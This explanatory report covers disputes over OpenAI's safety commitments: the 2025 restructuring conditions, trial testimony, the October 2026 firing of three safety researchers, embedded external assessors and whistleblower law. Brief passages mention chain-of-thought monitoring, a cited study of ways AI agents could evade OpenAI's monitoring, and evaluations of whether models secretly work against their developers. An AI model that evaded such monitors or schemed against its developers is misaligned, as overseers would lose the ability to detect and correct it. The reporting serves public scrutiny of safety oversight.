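The former employees' argument was weaker when they tried to show that OpenAI had a poor record. They stated as fact that OpenAI had "reneged" on its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, but on one reading of the promise, the company still had until 2027 to deliver.

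### What survived the restructuring

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It would still create a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Both officials had also heard from other critics, so it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed.

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025 after obtaining several conditions, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed in a public statement. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On matters of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require further precautions or stop a model's release, even if the company's own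 risk thresholds would permit it.

| Safeguard | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governs the company | The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In decisions about safety and security |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap |
| AGI technology | Reserved for the nonprofit | Microsoft has commercial rights until 2032, including to AGI |
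| Merge-and-assist clause | A promise in the Charter | Absent from the company's current principles |

The brief's main demand was that the nonprofit keep control, and OpenAI met it, at least formally. The conditions also directly address the fear that shareholders would make the company cut corners, but they do much less to preserve the merge-and-assist clause. In the example of the careful rival, the committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model to catch up, but none of the published conditions requires OpenAI to help the rival. OpenAI's directors could treat helping as a business decision, in which shareholders' interests count.

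The nonprofit could replace directors who made that choice, but it would need the will and the staff to do so. When the agreement became public, the Safety and Security Committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and the conditions required only two of them to be off it within a year.

### The OpenAI Files

Two watchdog groups had warned of this weakness in June 2025, after OpenAI changed its plan but before the final agreement. In *The OpenAI Files* (2025), they said the nonprofit might keep control in name while its board lost some of the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission.

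The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project compiled *The OpenAI Files* from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Former staff did not write the report, though people sometimes take its title to mean a leak by insiders. Nolan (2025) points out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material was already public. The report's four parts cover the restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. According to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the report draws on more than 200 sources, including accounts by dozens of former employees.

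Documents support some of the report's claims. Leaked papers back up its account of the exit terms. The report also compares OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of investors' returns "regardless of how the world evolves" with its December 2024 plan for a company that must "balance" shareholders' interests with others, and anyone can check that comparison. But OpenAI had already revised the 2024 plan by the time the report came out, so the later quotation no longer fully described OpenAI's intentions.

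Other claims rest on what former employees remembered or believed. Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" is his judgement of the company he had just left. The report also quotes Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, as saying, "I don’t feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI," and Ilya Sutskever as saying that Altman should not have his finger on the button. Both remarks come from an article by Karen Hao in The Atlantic, and Nolan reports that Murati made hers to staff in 2023. If Hao's account is accurate, they are good evidence that senior people distrusted Altman, but they don't identify a safety promise that he broke.

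Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, went further in the press release and accused Altman of having "refused to invest in product safety". The evidence doesn't support that. Even the former employees who complained about too little computing power described a company that spent less on safety than it had promised, not one that spent nothing. OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked it about the report.

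### Rosie Campbell in court

Rosie Campbell, listed in the brief as Rosemary, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his trial on 7 May 2026, so OpenAI's lawyers could question one of the twelve under oath.

Campbell said that OpenAI had become less of a research organisation and more of a product company while she was there. She worked on AGI Readiness, a team that studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare for them. In late 2024 OpenAI, which had already dissolved its Superalignment team, told the members of AGI Readiness that it was closing their team too. They could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her continue the work. About half the team left, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done",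 as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

OpenAI doesn't dispute that it closed the team. But no published commitment required it to keep one, and a company can move safety work into other departments without reducing it. Campbell's testimony is stronger evidence of what OpenAI valued than evidence that it broke a promise.

She also testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. The board was an internal group meant to examine models before release. Kokotajlo had raised the same concern in 2024. As Platformer noted then, it was his only specific complaint in the New York Times report on the "Right to Warn" letter, and he put it cautiously, as something "some employees believed". Microsoft denied it at the time. Campbell's testimony makes the complaint more credible because she gave it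 under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge it.

Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified about what may have been a separate incident. She said Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review before its launch in India. If these accounts are right, OpenAI had a safety check and failed to apply it. Nobody showed that the release in India had hurt anyone. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, argued that a board should not tolerate a launch without review even if the model turned out to be safe.

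Campbell made several concessions that helped OpenAI. She had signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023 because, she said, she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She also thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. When OpenAI's lawyers asked about the enormous computing power needed to develop AI, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

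That last answer is hard to reconcile with the Charter, in which OpenAI said it had to be at the leading edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society. If that is right, OpenAI needs a great deal of computing power and has to raise the money for it. OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of its mission the nonprofit could not afford. He replied that the nonprofit could have had more if its board had done its job.

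### The verdict

The trial did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). So the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, or on OpenAI's defence that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had sued because he could not control the company himself.

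Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That court does not appear to have ruled yet. If he won the appeal, the most likely result would be further proceedings on his own claims, which concern the charity he helped to fund. The former employees were not parties to the case, and a court could decide it without addressing what OpenAI told them when it hired them.

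### Interested witnesses

OpenAI answered both the brief and the open letter by saying that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, a direct competitor. This was true of Markov, who made the harshest accusations, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would "stand to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. The organisers of *Not for Private Gain* told Goldman that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic.

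A stronger version of OpenAI's point is that critics who work at Anthropic seem to accept for their own employer what they call dangerous at OpenAI, since Anthropic, as OpenAI noted, is a public benefit corporation too. *Not for Private Gain* answers that OpenAI had raised $130.5 million in donations as a charity and had promised to hold itself to a higher standard. It does not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

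Musk's motives are easier to question. OpenAI argued that he had sued mainly to undermine a competitor, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported, and two months before the brief he had led a $97.4 billion bid for the company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he agreed on the stand that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI had the same problem. This damages Musk's credibility more than that of the twelve. Markov wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk", and Campbell's view of xAI is unlikely to have pleased the lawyers who called her. *The OpenAI Files* also states that it took no money or help from Musk or any of OpenAI's competitors.

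Self-selection is a more serious problem, because people who leave a company over safety are more likely to sign a statement about it than people who left content or stayed. The number of statements also makes the group look larger than it is. Eighteen former OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter, the brief or *Not for Private Gain* by name, and seven of them signed more than one. Their signatures can't show what OpenAI's staff as a whole believed. The letter that most of the staff signed for Altman's return can't show this either, since Campbell signed it while doubting the company's direction.

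## Can OpenAI's safety staff raise concerns outside the company now?

Former OpenAI employees have been freer to criticise the company since it withdrew its exit terms in May 2024, but people who still work there have more to lose. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them say the company's stated reason was their contact with outside safety organisations.

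### The three dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records for the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead the team that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company has a risk under control.

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The newspaper did not identify the organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They also wrote on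 X about the reasons the company had given for firing them, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes those posts.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
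| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, IT failed to remove her access when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI has not answered these accounts one by one. It told NPR that all three fired researchers had broken policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no specifics, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

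The researchers say they stayed within their jobs and "the working norms of the time", while OpenAI says they broke a policy. Both could be true if, for example, staff routinely sent evaluators material that the written policy told them to clear with a manager first. OpenAI would then have enforced a rule it had let people ignore, which is close to the researchers' complaint that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The two sides disagree more sharply about whether there was a definite rule to break. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the letter describes those for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time".

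A few documents could settle most of this: the policies as they stood last summer, Korbak's messages to METR, the materials Balesni shared, and Wang's request to the IT department. OpenAI has published none of them, and METR declined to comment. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, wrote in comments carried by the Chinese news site Ifeng that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it matters a great deal what kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe that information publicly, but they don't explain why, as Korbak says, it gave him nothing in writing, since he would already know whatever he had shared.

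The motive is just as hard to establish. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a July petition on slowing the development of advanced AI, so speaking publicly about safety can't by itself explain why OpenAI fired these three. Wang's case fits Balesni's explanation least well, because an executive's inbox has nothing to do with outside safety groups. She suspects that the email was a pretext, but outsiders can't check this.

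### What the three asked for

The researchers addressed the letter to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. It is friendlier to OpenAI than most earlier statements by former staff. The researchers write that until the week they were dismissed, they could disagree openly and consult independent experts, and that this "is part of what made OpenAI special". They say they fear their colleagues are now afraid to do the same. They are therefore objecting to a recent change, whereas the "Right to Warn" signers of 2024 objected to restrictions that had been in place for years.

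Their first recommendation was that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They worried that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators much less access.

The second was to preserve "monitorability". Current models write out much of their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act, and developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The researchers warned that this check is becoming less reliable, and they asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that would weaken it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said much the same in public. Two days after one such statement, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in its own white paper as harder to monitor (Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch,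 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Astra came out a month before the letter, so its release did not break any undertaking that OpenAI gave in reply, and the next major model will be a better test of whether the company complies.

Thirdly, they asked OpenAI to reaffirm its culture of openness and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

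OpenAI said it agreed with all three recommendations. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI agreed "strongly" and that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Agreeing was easy for OpenAI, because the recommendations set no deadlines and the third would also help a company that wants to enforce its information policies. OpenAI does not appear to have published any general rules for staff since.

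### The embedded assessors

OpenAI did act on the first recommendation. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo Research, which Balesni helped found, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The research lab Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

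So OpenAI did not drop METR, which was the worst fear in the letter. METR had also published unwelcome findings three weeks after the firings, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which describes several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

But the access is not "employee-like". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that it is not comparable. Transluce's staff have six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Apollo Research has six people on site for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers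 worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

For anyone at OpenAI with a concern, the terms on talking to employees matter most. If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved in advance tells Apollo that she thinks a safety test was rushed, Apollo has to bring the company in before discussing any substance, so she can't raise the matter privately. If OpenAI has approved her, Apollo still can't publish what she says unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time".

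OpenAI can also ask for redactions and delays. Apollo's agreement lets the company request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce accepted a stricter limit and can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. The Safety and Security Committee will get the full version of Transluce's report, so how much the arrangement protects anyone depends on a few part-time directors.

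The firings did not cause all of these restrictions. In principles issued on 22 September, nine days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before publication and for the right to request redactions (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). There are ordinary reasons for both requests. For example, a report on how to evade a monitoring system would help attackers if it came out before the system was fixed.

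Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord that its president, Greg Brockman, had signed in late September. One of the accord's four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and the four agreements plausibly satisfy that. Altman has not kept his own promise, though he has not definitively broken it, since he does not seem to have given a date. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

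### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after OpenAI confirmed the firings, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Ifeng reported that he had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. That makes him an unusual critic, because other former employees complain about those rules.

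Robinson wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. Under what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", it releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson replied that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage. He wanted the kind of rigour found at nuclear power plants more than he wanted better rules.

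The comparison with nuclear power is a good one when it comes to the harm mistakes can do. A plant operator can't learn about meltdowns by letting them happen, and the Hugging Face breach, which Robinson cited, harmed a company that had never agreed to take part in a test. The comparison is weaker on how each field learns about its technology. Nuclear engineers work with well-understood physics and decades of operating records, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only once people use it. A company that stopped releasing models would lose some of that information. But this supports cautious, limited releases more than the hurried schedule Robinson objected to.

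OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security measures. Robinson criticised the company's culture, as Jan Leike did in 2024, but did not accuse it of breaking a particular promise. He repeated in a radio interview that the "culture is broken" (Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). No one has reported a link between his departure and the firings.

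### What the law protects

SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, also protects whistleblowing by employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would probably have covered all three fired researchers, but it leaves out contractors and most other staff. California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected law-breaking.

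The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee does not have to show that the danger is illegal. The "Right to Warn" signers had objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

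These rules protect her only if she tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague covered by the same rules who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. They don't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. OpenAI could not lawfully have fired Korbak for warning his manager or the attorney general of a catastrophic danger, but these rules would not have protected him if he had given METR the same warning, even though OpenAI had brought METR in to look for such dangers.

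If an employee who sues shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the law requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the researchers' public complaint is mostly about their contact with outside groups, so they would first have to identify a report they made to someone on the list.

In May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company, but it would not cover reports to the press or private evaluators either. The bill does not appear to have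 become law.

### The four demands of 2024

OpenAI has largely met the first demand in the "Right to Warn" letter, which was to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and stop using equity as a threat. SB 53 now also forbids contracts that would stop covered employees from making protected reports. Robinson was able to publish his essay, and Korbak and colleagues mention no threats to their equity or demands for silence.

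The second demand was for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. Covered employees can also report to the attorney general. Nobody has created an independent expert body that staff can approach without the company's knowledge. The November agreements do not provide one, because OpenAI controls which employees the assessors may talk to.

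The third, a culture of open criticism, is the hardest to judge. The July petition suggests that hundreds of employees felt safe enough to sign a public appeal. The firings may have changed that. Wang wrote that the message to those still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI denies this, but the employees best placed to say whether she is right could be risking their jobs by speaking.

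OpenAI has never accepted the fourth demand, that a company should not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would require it to. None of the three people fired in October says they published anything confidential, and in their letter they deny responsibility for a leak to The Information about less monitorable model designs, so the firings did not directly test this demand. An employee who did go to the press would be in a weaker position than those three were.
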